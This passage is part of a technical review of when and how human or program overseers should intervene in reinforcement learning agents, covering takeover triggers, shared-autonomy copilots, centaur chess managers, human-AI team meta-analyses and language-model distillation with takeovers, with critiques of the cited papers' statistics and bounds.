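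UniIntervene's more reliable benefit is therefore that it reduces the person's work during training. In the second study, a person controlled 54 percent of the robot's steps with HIL-SERL and 19 percent with UniIntervene. These figures exclude the work of preparing UniIntervene, which uses earlier recordings that include human interventions to learn how to recover.

The failure predictor may have lowered the success rate, although the difference from ordinary HIL-SERL is only four episodes in 100. The researchers attribute its weaker results to failures that are hard to see, such as a memory module that is almost in its slot. The predictor's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed failures and false alarms, was only 0.33 on held-out data for that task and 0.25 for towel folding.

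Good timing isn't enough either. UniIntervene normally picks a promising earlier state and steers the robot towards it. When the researchers removed this target on two tasks, the program still detected the need for intervention just as accurately, but the average success rate fell from 95 to 85 percent. This result is only suggestive, because each version had just 40 test episodes.

The *UniIntervene++* method had the highest average success in the second study, 89.67 percent, and a person controlled only 0.77 percent of the steps. But programs also took over, and together people and programs controlled 56 percent of the steps, slightly more than people controlled with HIL-SERL. As the robot improved at ring transfer, the scheduler raised the agent's share of control from 36 to 91 percent.

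The savings in human time can be substantial. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. In the longest run, ring transfer, a person controlled the arm for 0.3 percent of the time, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, a person was in control for 39 percent of the time, which would be about 51 minutes in a run of the same length. Someone still has to be present throughout in case the robot does something unsafe, so the saving in attention is smaller than the saving in hands-on control.

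### Learning from corrections to a different agent

An experiment with drones isolates the effect of demonstrations, because nobody took over from the agents while they were learning. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) simulated an airport where five drones must intercept an intruder before it enters a restricted zone. The agents learned with a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

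Eleven people first controlled all five drones themselves by setting points for them to fly to. They then supervised a trained agent flying the drones, and took over when they wanted to correct it. Islam and colleagues saved 500 winning episodes of each kind, along with 500 from the trained agent alone. New agents then learned from their own experience and one of these three sets of recordings. The recordings made up 30 percent of the data in each update. The researchers ran each version with five random seeds.

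In the harder of two scenarios, where the intruder's route varied at random, the unassisted agent reached a success rate of about 80 percent after 3,500 training episodes. The agent with the corrected recordings passed 80 percent after 1,000 episodes and ended about 10 percent ahead. Recordings of people in full control and recordings of the trained agent also sped up learning, but by less, and their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

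Islam and colleagues think the corrected recordings had an advantage because they were more varied. Each set had the same number of winning episodes, but the corrected episodes visited 4,116 more distinct positions than the trained agent's episodes and 2,761 more than those in which people had full control. People and the trained agent tended to fly in different areas, and the corrected episodes covered both.

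The new agents could perform better than the people, who won only 64 percent of their episodes in this scenario when in full control. Keeping only the winning episodes removed many of the people's mistakes from the recordings, and the new agents also learned from their own rewards.

The result doesn't show that live takeovers would have had the same effect. The people corrected an agent that already won about 85 percent of the time, so the method requires a good agent before it can help train another. A beginner would make different mistakes and need different corrections, and live takeovers would also change which situations the agent encountered.

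The p-values reported by Islam and colleagues overstate the evidence. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking their results and produces a statistic called U. With five runs in each group, U can't exceed 25 and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008. Yet they report a U of 74.5 and a p-value of about 0.0002 when comparing corrected recordings with human demonstrations. The test must therefore have included more than one result per run, probably from different points in training. Results from the same run aren't independent, so the p-values are too small.

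Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) used 250 human demonstrations in earlier work, *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework*. They tried adding a term that directly rewards the agent for preferring the demonstrated action, but left it out because it didn't improve learning in their initial experiments. The agents could still learn from the demonstrations in the usual way, by updating their value estimates with the rewards that followed each action.

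Correcting the drones took each person about 30 to 40 minutes, or five and a half to seven and a half hours in total. Participants rated it as less mentally demanding, less frustrating and less effortful than controlling all the drones themselves. However, they always did the corrections second, after practising with the controls, so experience may explain some of the difference.

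## Does overriding a trained agent improve its play?

In the drone study, people corrected an agent that had finished training, and Islam and colleagues used the corrections to train other agents. Corrections can also raise the score of the game in progress. A frozen agent can't adapt to being overruled, so the veto formula gives the rule's full effect.

An overseer who plays better than the agent can easily improve its results by overriding it. A grandmaster who overrules a beginner on every move will raise the beginner's score, but the grandmaster could score just as well alone. A stricter test is whether the pair plays better than either member alone. The pair can pass only if each member is right in some situations where the other is wrong, and someone or something can tell those situations apart.

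### Choosing between two chess players

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments let people enter paired with a chess program. These pairs consistently took first place, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such pairs to find out where the advantage might come from.

Maia, a neural network that learned to imitate human games, stands in for the human and plays at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. Neither searches ahead. They play as a team against a version of the chess engine Stockfish. When Maia and Leela agree on a move, the team plays it. When they disagree, a "manager" acts as the overseer and picks one of the two proposals.

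Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers, each over 1,000 games from varied openings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Stockfish as manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 |
| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | 0.5435 |
| "Oracle" that simulates the rest of the game | 0.799 |

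Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so mixing two players has no benefit in itself.

To train the reinforcement learning manager, the researchers recorded every disagreement between Maia and Leela in a set of games. From each disagreement, they played the game out twice, once from Maia's move and once from Leela's, with the current manager making the later choices. They used the two results to estimate what each move was worth to the team, and trained the next version of the manager on these estimates. The manager receives the board position but not the proposed moves, so it has to learn which player's move to choose in each kind of position.

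Stockfish was a poor manager despite being a strong player. At its deepest search setting, it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself, but the team it managed never scored above 0.501 at any setting. Stockfish rates each proposed move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela play the remaining moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this "curse of knowledge" probably explains why a deeper search helped so little.

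The comparison with Maia and Leela also leaves out the manager's own ability. A manager that could score 0.942 alone should play the game itself, so teams managed by a strong engine fail the stricter test if the manager counts as a member. The trained manager is better evidence of a real team effect because it can't play chess by itself.

The oracle shows how much better a manager's choices could be. At each disagreement, it plays out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent, which no manager could do in a real game. It rarely chose the weaker player, so most of the potential gain seems to come from a few important decisions. These are hard to identify, especially when the players are unequal. When Maia was paired with a somewhat stronger Leela, the trained manager still beat Leela alone, though by less than Stockfish did as manager. With two even stronger versions of Leela, neither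 manager improved on Leela alone. The oracle still did, so some of Maia's moves would have helped, but the managers couldn't identify them.

A simple rule did badly as manager. The researchers described each position with 15 ordinary chess features, such as the number of pieces and the freedom of the king. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff, chose the same player every time, while a deep network that used only these features scored 0.47. The regression failed under one training procedure, and different features might have worked. The trained managers were specific to one pair of players and one opponent, and no real people took part.

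### The best correction depends on who plays next

Any expert overseer could make the mistake Stockfish made as a manager. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to avoid it. There, a program corrects a human chess player, but the mathematics is the same when a person corrects an agent. If the overseer can intervene only once, the best replacement is the move with the highest Q-value for the player who has to continue, which may not be the engine's top-ranked move.

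Suppose a sharp move wins by force if the player finds three difficult follow-up moves, and loses otherwise. An engine recommends the move because it would find all three. A player who finds each with probability 0.7 would win only about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). If a quiet alternative gives that player a 60 percent chance of winning, the quiet move is the better correction.

If the engine also supplies two of the three follow-ups, the sharp move wins 70 percent of the time. It then becomes better than the quiet move, assuming the extra help wouldn't improve the quiet move's chances much.

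Narayanan and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. They trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people of a given rating move and how their games turn out. They then replaced one move in each of 500,000 positions and let the network play the rest of the game. At every rating, the best move for the player led to better results than the engine's move. The difference was over 2 percentage points for near-beginners rated 800, but only about 0.3 points for experts rated 2400, who follow up the engine's moves much better.

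In full games, the program intervened whenever the expected gain exceeded a threshold, so a lower threshold meant more interventions. For players rated 800, the player-specific corrections were better than the engine's even when the program made half of the moves. For players rated 2400, they were better only when the program intervened on about 5 percent of moves or fewer.

Frequent intervention favours the engine because the player's Q-values don't account for further help, so they are too low for difficult positions that the engine could later rescue. At an intervention rate of 100 percent, the engine plays by itself.

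The researchers also tested single corrections on 20 chess players in 600 games. Each game began just after one of three moves, either a move typical of the player, the engine's move or the player-specific move, and the player continued from there. Among players rated below 2000, the player-specific moves led to significantly more wins than either alternative. In the lowest-rated group, the advantage was more than 35 percentage points. Among players rated above 2000, the player-specific moves did no better than the engine's.

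These differences are much larger than a player would see in ordinary games, because the researchers used only positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. They estimated that detecting the average effect could take tens of thousands of games. Choosing positions this way also tends to pick ones where the model overestimated the advantage, which may be why the advantage disappeared for the strongest players.

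How an overseer should intervene in a reinforcement learning agent's play depends on how often they plan to do it. An overseer who rarely intervenes should steer the agent towards situations it can handle. One who intervenes often can choose more ambitious actions, because they can help with what follows.

### Thresholds for shared control

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tests a system in which a program checks every command a person gives. The person plays Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. The program, called a "copilot", learned the Q-value of each action by reinforcement learning. It sees the spacecraft's position and speed and the pilot's commands, but not the flags.

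The copilot permits an action if:

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest Q-values of any action in that state, and α is the tolerance. At α = 0 only the best action passes, and at α = 1 every action does. If the pilot's action fails the test, the copilot carries out the permitted action most similar to it, perhaps keeping the same steering but switching on the main engine.

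For example, suppose the best action is worth 10, the worst is worth −10 and α is 0.6. The cutoff is −10 + 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the copilot lets through an action worth 1 and replaces one worth −5.

The cutoff is set relative to the range of action values in each state, so it does not account for how much is at stake. If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9.8, the cutoff is 9.88, and the copilot overrules a pilot who picks the worst action even though this saves only 0.2 points. The pruning rule of Abel and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures the gap in points.

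Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot was a good player with slow reactions, the noisy pilot sometimes took random actions, and the steering-only pilot never used the main engine. The pairs' results come from the last 100 episodes of the copilot's training, with ten seeds:

| Pilot | Landed, alone | Crashed, alone | Landed, with copilot | Crashed, with copilot |
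|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 28.7% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| Steering-only | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% |
| None (copilot alone) | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The copilot alone usually kept the spacecraft from crashing but rarely landed in the right place, because it didn't have the landing site's location. The laggy pilot had the location but couldn't fly well enough. Together they earned an average reward of 8, compared with −133 for the pilot alone and −151 for the copilot alone.

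Twelve people then played with and without the copilot, and all of them landed more often and crashed less often with it. The human-copilot pairs also landed significantly more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed significantly more often too. Whether a pair does better than the copilot alone therefore depends on how heavily crashes are weighted relative to landings.

A test with four people flying a real quadrotor gave similar results but little evidence about the threshold, because the researchers set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise. The copilot therefore never overruled a command and flew the quadrotor only when the person was not pressing a key.

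### Smaller corrections and fewer interventions

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, adapted the idea to controls that vary smoothly, such as engine thrust. Their copilot adds a correction to the pilot's command. It learns to make the smallest corrections that keep the expected return above a minimum. The return covers general hazards such as crashing, but not the pilot's goal. In Lunar Lander, sixteen people landed far more often with this copilot, and it also helped them fly to a floating target, a task it hadn't trained on.

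A copilot that optimizes only for safety can also keep a pilot from completing its task. In a simulated drone task, a copilot trained with a laggy pilot reduced that pilot's crashes from 23.4 to 0.8 percent, but it also reduced successful flights from 67.6 to 6 percent. The average reward still rose from −24 to −0.3, presumably because reaching the target earned no reward. Schaff and Walter didn't test any copilot alone, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a pair did better than both of its members would have done alone.

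Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, replaced the tolerance α with a penalty of λ points for each intervention. The copilot learns to intervene roughly when doing so gains more than λ points. With simulated pilots, this method needed fewer interventions than the α rule to reach a given return in almost every test. A fixed budget of interventions per episode did worse, particularly with a laggy pilot, whose long games needed a larger budget.

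In Super Mario Bros., the penalty method earned nearly the best return the researchers had seen while overriding 21 percent of the pilot's actions. The pilot was a good player that sometimes pressed random buttons, and the copilot could see the whole screen. A program playing alone could presumably have done at least as well. Limiting interventions makes sense there because people want to play the game themselves, not because it raises the score.

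### When the person is the one who filters

Some of this carries over when a person oversees a trained agent. The overseer can still allow any action that is nearly as good as the best one, and a threshold measured in points still prevents trivial vetoes.

The preference for the most similar permitted action is harder to justify for a frozen agent. Reddy and colleagues wanted to preserve the pilot's knowledge of where to land. They also wanted pilots to feel the effects of their own commands, because people control the spacecraft less well when they can't. A frozen agent doesn't need that feedback and usually has no comparable knowledge, so its overseer can choose the replacement with the highest Q-value, given how the agent will act afterward.

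The overseer also needs a source of Q-values other than the agent. An agent that always takes the action it values most will pass any test based on its own values, even when those values are badly wrong. A person's judgement can serve as the separate source, but the copilot in Lunar Lander estimates the value of every action 50 times a second, which a person can't do.

### What the person can see and the agent can't

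The pilots in Lunar Lander remained useful no matter how well the copilot flew, because they could see the flags. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) works out in general when a person remains useful, and concludes that a person can be valuable even if their decisions are worse than random.

In one example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, which all affect how well the drug works. An automated agent has a perfect model of the problem, but for privacy reasons it has access only to the hormone level.

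When the hormone level is low, giving the drug and withholding it each lead to a healthy patient 55 percent of the time, averaged over the mood and wealth that the agent can't see. The physician uses that information badly, and the chosen treatment works only 25 percent of the time. The opposite treatment works 85 percent of the time, so an agent that knows what the physician intends can do very well by choosing the opposite.

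Over a long simulation, the total rewards were:

| Who decides | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Agent that ignores the physician | 12,162 |
| Agent that sees the physician's intended treatment | 19,650 |

This pair easily outperforms either member alone, but it would fail under an ordinary veto rule. If the physician could overrule the agent, the chance of a good result at a low hormone level would drop from 55 percent towards 25 percent. The physician's choice is useful as information, but someone has to work out what it implies before acting on it.

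Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an optimal agent never does worse by taking the person's intended action into account, and that it gains nothing if the person's decisions depend only on things the agent can observe. The second result applies to the best possible policies, and real agents fall short of those, so an overseer who sees only what the agent sees can still improve its play by catching its mistakes. More training could reduce those mistakes, but it can't replace information that only the overseer has.

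The researchers also limited how often the agent could consult the physician. With advice at up to 10 percent of visits, the agent earned about 11 percent of the extra reward that constant advice would bring. At 50 percent it earned about 46 percent, and at 90 percent about 88 percent. Choosing carefully when to ask helped little, because the physician's knowledge mattered at every visit. It could help far more in the chess games, where a few decisions mattered much more than the rest.

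### Experiments with people and AI

The chess and medical examples show that a pair can beat both of its members, but they don't show how often real pairs do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

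The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better member alone (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). Reporting only the first comparison would make the average combination look successful.

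The relative skill of the two members made a large difference:

| Experiments | Combination compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something | 0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the loss on tasks that involved making choices. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

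In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73 percent accurate both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

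A person who sees a proposal and can reject it is much like an overseer with a veto, so the results give some reason to expect that a person who plays worse than a trained agent will lower the agent's score by overruling it freely. The evidence is indirect, however. The experiments include tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, where a decision doesn't affect the next problem, while a veto also changes which states an agent reaches. People also typically made the final choice in every case, while an intervention rule might be triggered on one decision in a thousand. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular human-AI pair.

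The people in these experiments may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies, from 74 publications. Only ten included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case, and the typical study gave participants 30 cases and no practice. Compared with the better of the human or AI alone, human–AI combinations had an estimated effect size (g) of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

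The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when there was no feedback (g = −0.31) and a possible gain when there was (g = 0.30, with a 95 percent credible interval from −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other features of the studies that provided feedback could explain the difference.

An overseer with a veto gets only part of this feedback, because they see what happens after the actions they allow but never find out whether the ones they blocked would have worked. An overseer could therefore watch an agent for a long time without realizing that they veto too often, unless they can replay the blocked actions in a simulator.

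## What should trigger an intervention, and are simple triggers good enough?

An ideal trigger would fire whenever the replacement action has a higher Q-value than the agent's proposed action. Designers rarely know these Q-values, so they instead monitor predicted harm, disagreement with the overseer, loss of value, the importance of the state, or the agent's uncertainty.

### Five triggers for one overtaking manoeuvre

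Suppose an agent driving a car behind a slow truck proposes to overtake. The overseer is a cautious teacher policy that would almost always stay behind. The teacher's expected return is 20 if it drives from here, 19.5 if the agent pulls out and the teacher then takes over, and −10 if the agent accelerates into the truck.

| What the rule measures | The rule fires if | Value here | Threshold | Veto? |
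|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm | probability of a crash > η | 0.02 | 0.05 | No |
| Disagreement | π_T(a) < η | 0.03 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Loss of value | V_T(s) − Q_T(s, a) > ε | 0.5 | 1.2 | No |
| Importance of the state | max Q_T(s, ·) − min Q_T(s, ·) > t | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| Uncertainty | variance of the proposed actions > v | 0.01 | 0.05 | No |

Here π_T is the teacher's policy, and V_T and Q_T are its values. For the last rule, the designer trains several copies of the agent's network and measures how much their proposed actions differ. In this invented example, two of the five rules can block a manoeuvre that loses only half a point.

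An intervention can't always lower a high predicted risk, so SAILR's trigger subtracts the risk of its backup policy. In a driving example from *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan), a predictor trained on people's interventions was still likely to trigger a request for help after the danger had passed, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards.

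The disagreement rule blocks overtaking just because the teacher wouldn't do it, which is a good reason only if the teacher's driving is close to optimal.

The value rule avoids this mistake, but it needs a reward function and accurate Q-values. The Q-values also assume that the teacher will keep driving afterwards, much as Stockfish's ratings assumed that Stockfish would keep playing, even when it was managing weaker chess players. If the teacher would drop back behind the truck, overtaking looks worse than it would be with the agent driving.

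The importance rule depends only on the state, so it would trigger an intervention even if the agent proposed to stay behind the truck. An agent trained with takeovers under this rule gets little practice in the states that matter most.

A rule that requests help only when the agent is uncertain misses confident mistakes. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. The agent needed help, but its uncertainty stayed below the threshold. Later in training, the same rule triggered a request for help on a curve the agent could already handle.

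### Spending a limited amount of advice

The importance rule goes back to Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget* (2013). They studied a teacher policy that advises a learning agent on which action to take, but only a limited number of times. The teacher therefore has to decide in which states to give advice.

One measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst Q-values. If braking behind a truck is worth 23 and accelerating is worth 8, the importance is 15. On an empty road, where the values might be 10 and 9.8, it is 0.2. With a threshold of 5, the teacher would give advice behind the truck but not on the empty road.

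The budget makes the threshold harder to choose. Suppose a teacher can advise 100 times in 10,000 decisions. If a tenth of the states exceed the threshold, the budget could run out after about 1,000 decisions, before the agent has reached the harder parts of the task. If only one state in 1,000 exceeds it, the teacher gives advice about ten times and leaves 90 chances unused.

A teacher that can see the agent's proposed action can save more of its budget by staying silent when that action is good. The value rule, which does this, resembles the importance rule but uses the proposed action instead of the worst one, so it measures the harm the agent is about to do rather than the most harm it could do.

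### How a cautious teacher can hold an agent back

*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares disagreement and value triggers in detail. Its method, TS2C, is meant for teachers that are not very good at the task. TS2C belongs to the same line of work as EGPO, which trains simulated cars using an expert's takeovers.

The disagreement trigger averages the log-probability that the agent gives to the teacher's actions, weighted by the teacher's own probabilities, and fires if the average is below a threshold ε. Suppose the teacher stays behind the truck with probability 0.95, while the agent pulls out with probability 0.9. The average is 0.95 × ln 0.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.9, or about −2.2. If the threshold is −1, the teacher takes over and stays behind the truck. The same thing happens at the next step. The agent never completes an overtake,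 so it can't learn from experience that overtaking would be faster.

The value trigger instead fires if:

V_T(s) − E[Q_T(s, a)] > ε

The average is over the actions the agent might choose. With the Q-values above, the agent's policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 19.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 19.55, which is 0.45 below the teacher's 20. That gap is smaller than the threshold of 1.2 used in the driving experiments, so the agent could act without intervention.

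Xue and colleagues prove a bound for each trigger. Write π′ for the combined policy that collects the training data, and β for the share of steps that the teacher controls, with later steps discounted. For the disagreement trigger, the bound in the appendix reads:

|J(π′) − J(π_T)| ≤ √2 · (1 − β) · R · √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward per step, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The version in the main text, Theorem 3.3, clearly contains a misprint. It has the teacher's return where the combined policy's return should be, so it compares the teacher with itself.

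The sign of H also appears to be wrong. The proof uses the KL divergence between the teacher's policy and the agent's, which equals −H minus the average log-probability used by the trigger. While the agent is in control, that average is at least ε, so the divergence is at most −H − ε, not the published H − ε. The published term is merely loose for discrete actions, where H is never negative, but it can be too small for continuous actions such as steering, where H can be negative. The correction also reverses the paper's advice that an agent can differ more from a teacher whose actions are more random.

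Either way, the bound, like the similar one from Huang and colleagues, is too loose to prove that a weak teacher holds the agent back, so the overtaking example is the better argument. In that example, the corrected term is about √0.8. With R at 1, γ at 0.99 and the teacher in control 5 percent of the time, the bound allows the two returns to differ by about 12,000 points, although no policy can earn more than 100.

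The value trigger has a simpler bound:

J(π′) ≥ J(π_T) − (1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ)

The bound follows from the performance difference lemma, with the teacher's policy as the baseline. Steps where the teacher acts don't change the expected return, and steps where the agent acts each lower it by at most ε, because otherwise the teacher would have taken over. The discounted number of agent steps is (1 − β)/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by ε gives the bound. There is no corresponding limit on how much the combined policy can outperform the teacher.

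The paper's definition of β weights each step by how much the two policies disagree, but this proof works only with the unweighted share. The appendix restates the theorem without the factor (1 − β), which makes the bound slightly weaker but avoids the problem.

The driving experiments used γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.2, and the teacher intervened on less than 5 percent of steps. At 5 percent, the combined policy could earn up to 0.95 × 1.2 / 0.01 = 114 discounted points less than the teacher. That loss would be large, since the expert policy that Cai and colleagues later trained in the same simulator averaged 336.5 points per trip before discounting. This guarantee is therefore also loose, though far tighter than the one for the disagreement trigger.

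The reward can include a penalty of η points for each crash or similar safety violation. The resulting bound on violations rises as the combined policy earns more than the teacher. If η is 10 and the combined policy earns 50 extra points from driving, the bound allows five more violations. A value trigger therefore lets the agent trade safety for reward, unless the penalty is very large.

### What happened with weak teachers

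Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. They trained a driving policy with PPO and saved it at three stages, which gave them a good, a mediocre and a poor teacher. They ran each method with four random seeds.

TS2C agents reached about the same performance with all three teachers within 200,000 steps. EGPO and a version of importance advising did much worse with the mediocre and poor teachers, whose own performance seemed to limit the agents they taught. TS2C agents also had fewer crashes and other violations during training.

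With the mediocre teacher, TS2C agents earned more reward on the test scenes than unassisted agents trained with SAC or PPO, and committed fewer violations while learning. SAC is the closer comparison because TS2C's updates are based on it. However, TS2C begins with 50,000 steps of driving by the teacher, which it uses to learn the teacher's Q-values, so the benefit includes what the agent gains from that data.

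The comparison with importance advising is less informative than the one with EGPO. MetaDrive has continuous actions, so Xue and colleagues couldn't compare the Q-values of every action. They sampled ten actions from the teacher's policy and used the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. If a teacher never drives towards an obstacle, none of the ten actions will do so, and the state will look unimportant even when the agent is about to crash.

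The clearest evidence for the value trigger is that TS2C performed poorly when the disagreement trigger replaced it and the rest of the method stayed the same. The full method also intervenes when several estimates of the teacher's Q-values vary too much, since the agent may have reached unfamiliar states. Using several estimates was important, but the exact variance threshold had little effect.

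Disagreement was a good enough trigger in one task. EGPO performed best on Pendulum, where the agent controls a single force, but struggled with two simulated walking robots. Xue and colleagues think the best action in Pendulum is never far from the teacher's, so staying close to the teacher does little harm.

EGPO also did very badly with one teacher trained with SAC. That teacher's choices were less random, so it gave a low probability to almost any action other than its own and took over much more often. A disagreement threshold that suits one teacher can therefore be far too strict for another that drives equally well.

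### Fixed thresholds against adaptive and learned ones

A fixed threshold can become unsuitable as an agent improves, so Cai and colleagues' adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) keeps updating its estimate of when the agent is likely to disagree with the overseer. In their experiments, the overseer is a trained policy.

AIM trains a network to output −1 for the overseer's actions and +1 for agent actions that differ too much from the overseer's. It also passes these scores back to earlier steps, so a high score can indicate a later disagreement. The agent asks for help if its score is in the top 5 percent of scores for states in its own stored experience. The overseer then stays in control until the two proposed actions are close.

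The comparison methods, Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, use uncertainty. Every agent learned by imitating the overseer's actions, without reward, and could use up to 2,000 of the overseer's steps. The results are averages over five seeds, using the best saved version from each:

| Method | Driving: success | Driving: intervention rate | Grid navigation: success | Grid navigation: intervention rate |
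|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-DAgger | 60% | 55% | 38% | 36% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 58% | 21% | 42% | 27% |
| AIM | 82% | 24% | 63% | 9% |
| Overseer alone | 84% | – | 78% | – |

AIM's agents were much better in both tasks. Cai and colleagues say that AIM also needs fewer interventions, but it needed fewer than Thrifty-DAgger only in the grid task and early in the driving task. Over the whole driving task, AIM's intervention rate was slightly higher than Thrifty-DAgger's.

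When AIM no longer passed scores back to earlier steps, its success rate in driving fell to 57 percent, about the same as the uncertainty methods, even though its threshold still adapted. Looking ahead therefore seems to have been essential, and the moving threshold may not explain AIM's advantage. The experiments don't include a version of AIM with a fixed threshold, so they don't show how much the adaptation added.

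The threshold's form also limits how far it can adapt, because about 5 percent of the stored states will always be in the top 5 percent, however good the agent becomes. If the total intervention rate falls, it is probably because takeovers get shorter or the agent reaches fewer troublesome states.

Xue, An and Yan replaced the threshold with a second agent that learns when to hand over control. Their method, AGSA, estimates the long-term value of handing over and of not handing over, and chooses the option with the higher value. The second agent learns from the overseer's judgments of whether each request for help was justified and whether the latest takeover went better than the one before.

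The AGSA experiments used simulated robots, with policies of low, medium and high skill as overseers. Some runs used simpler triggers in place of the learned one and left the rest of the training unchanged. The scores are averages over the three skill levels, with four seeds each, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a reference expert.

| Trigger | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
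| Learned by the second agent | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| Predictor of failures | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| Threshold on uncertainty | 81 | 18 | 22 |

The uncertainty threshold came fairly close on Hopper, a one-legged robot that Xue, An and Yan describe as relatively simple to control, but did badly on the other two robots. The failure predictor did well on two robots but very badly on Walker2d. A simple trigger that works in one task can therefore fail in a similar one.

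AGSA's advantage may come partly from better information. In these experiments, a program simulated the overseer's feedback using the task's rewards and a value function, which indicate how well the task is going. The uncertainty threshold used neither.

AGSA also did well with real people in a driving test with three seeds per method. The participants were students new to the simulator, and the researchers added random delays to make their control less precise. AGSA's agents reached the destination in 40 percent of test drives. Agents trained with RLIF, in which a person watches throughout and decides when to take over, succeeded in 19 percent, and those trained with Ensemble-DAgger in none. People were involved in 40 percent of the steps with AGSA and all of the steps with RLIF. But the methods also differ in how their agents learn, so the result is weaker evidence about triggers than the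 robot experiments are. AGSA's agents also averaged 5.8 safety violations per test drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's, perhaps because they drove further.

### Triggers for language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied the same ideas to language models that carry out tasks over many turns, such as shopping on a simulated website. In on-policy distillation, a small model attempts the task and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the overseer, assigns to each word or part of a word. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this method doesn't train the small model on a reward, but someone still has to decide when the larger model should take over.

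*DASH-OPD* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses accumulated disagreement between a small model and a large one as its trigger. On each of the small model's turns, a program measures how much more likely the chosen action is under the small model than under the large one. It compares this figure with those from earlier turns and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The large model takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. It hands control back when a separate total, based on how well the small model agrees with the large model's actions, crosses a second threshold.

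In tasks of up to 30 turns, the threshold for a takeover is a running total of 3. Results of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 on successive turns add up to 3.6 and trigger a takeover, but a spike of 2.5 followed by −1 doesn't, because it leaves a total of 1.5. Engineers call this delayed switching hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off repeatedly.

Xia and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions. One version judged each turn by itself, with both thresholds reduced to 40 percent of their usual values because single results are smaller than totals. Another never handed control back after a takeover. WebShop is the shopping task, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and ScienceWorld is a virtual laboratory. The figures are average scores for WebShop and ScienceWorld, and success rates for ALFWorld:

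| Small model and trigger | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, no takeovers | 32.0 | 26.3% | 27.2 |
| Each turn judged by itself | 35.9 | 28.8% | 34.0 |
| Control never handed back | 32.3 | 27.7% | 32.1 |
| Full method | 43.5 | 32.9% | 38.5 |
| 4 billion parameters, no takeovers | 35.1 | 36.5% | 43.7 |
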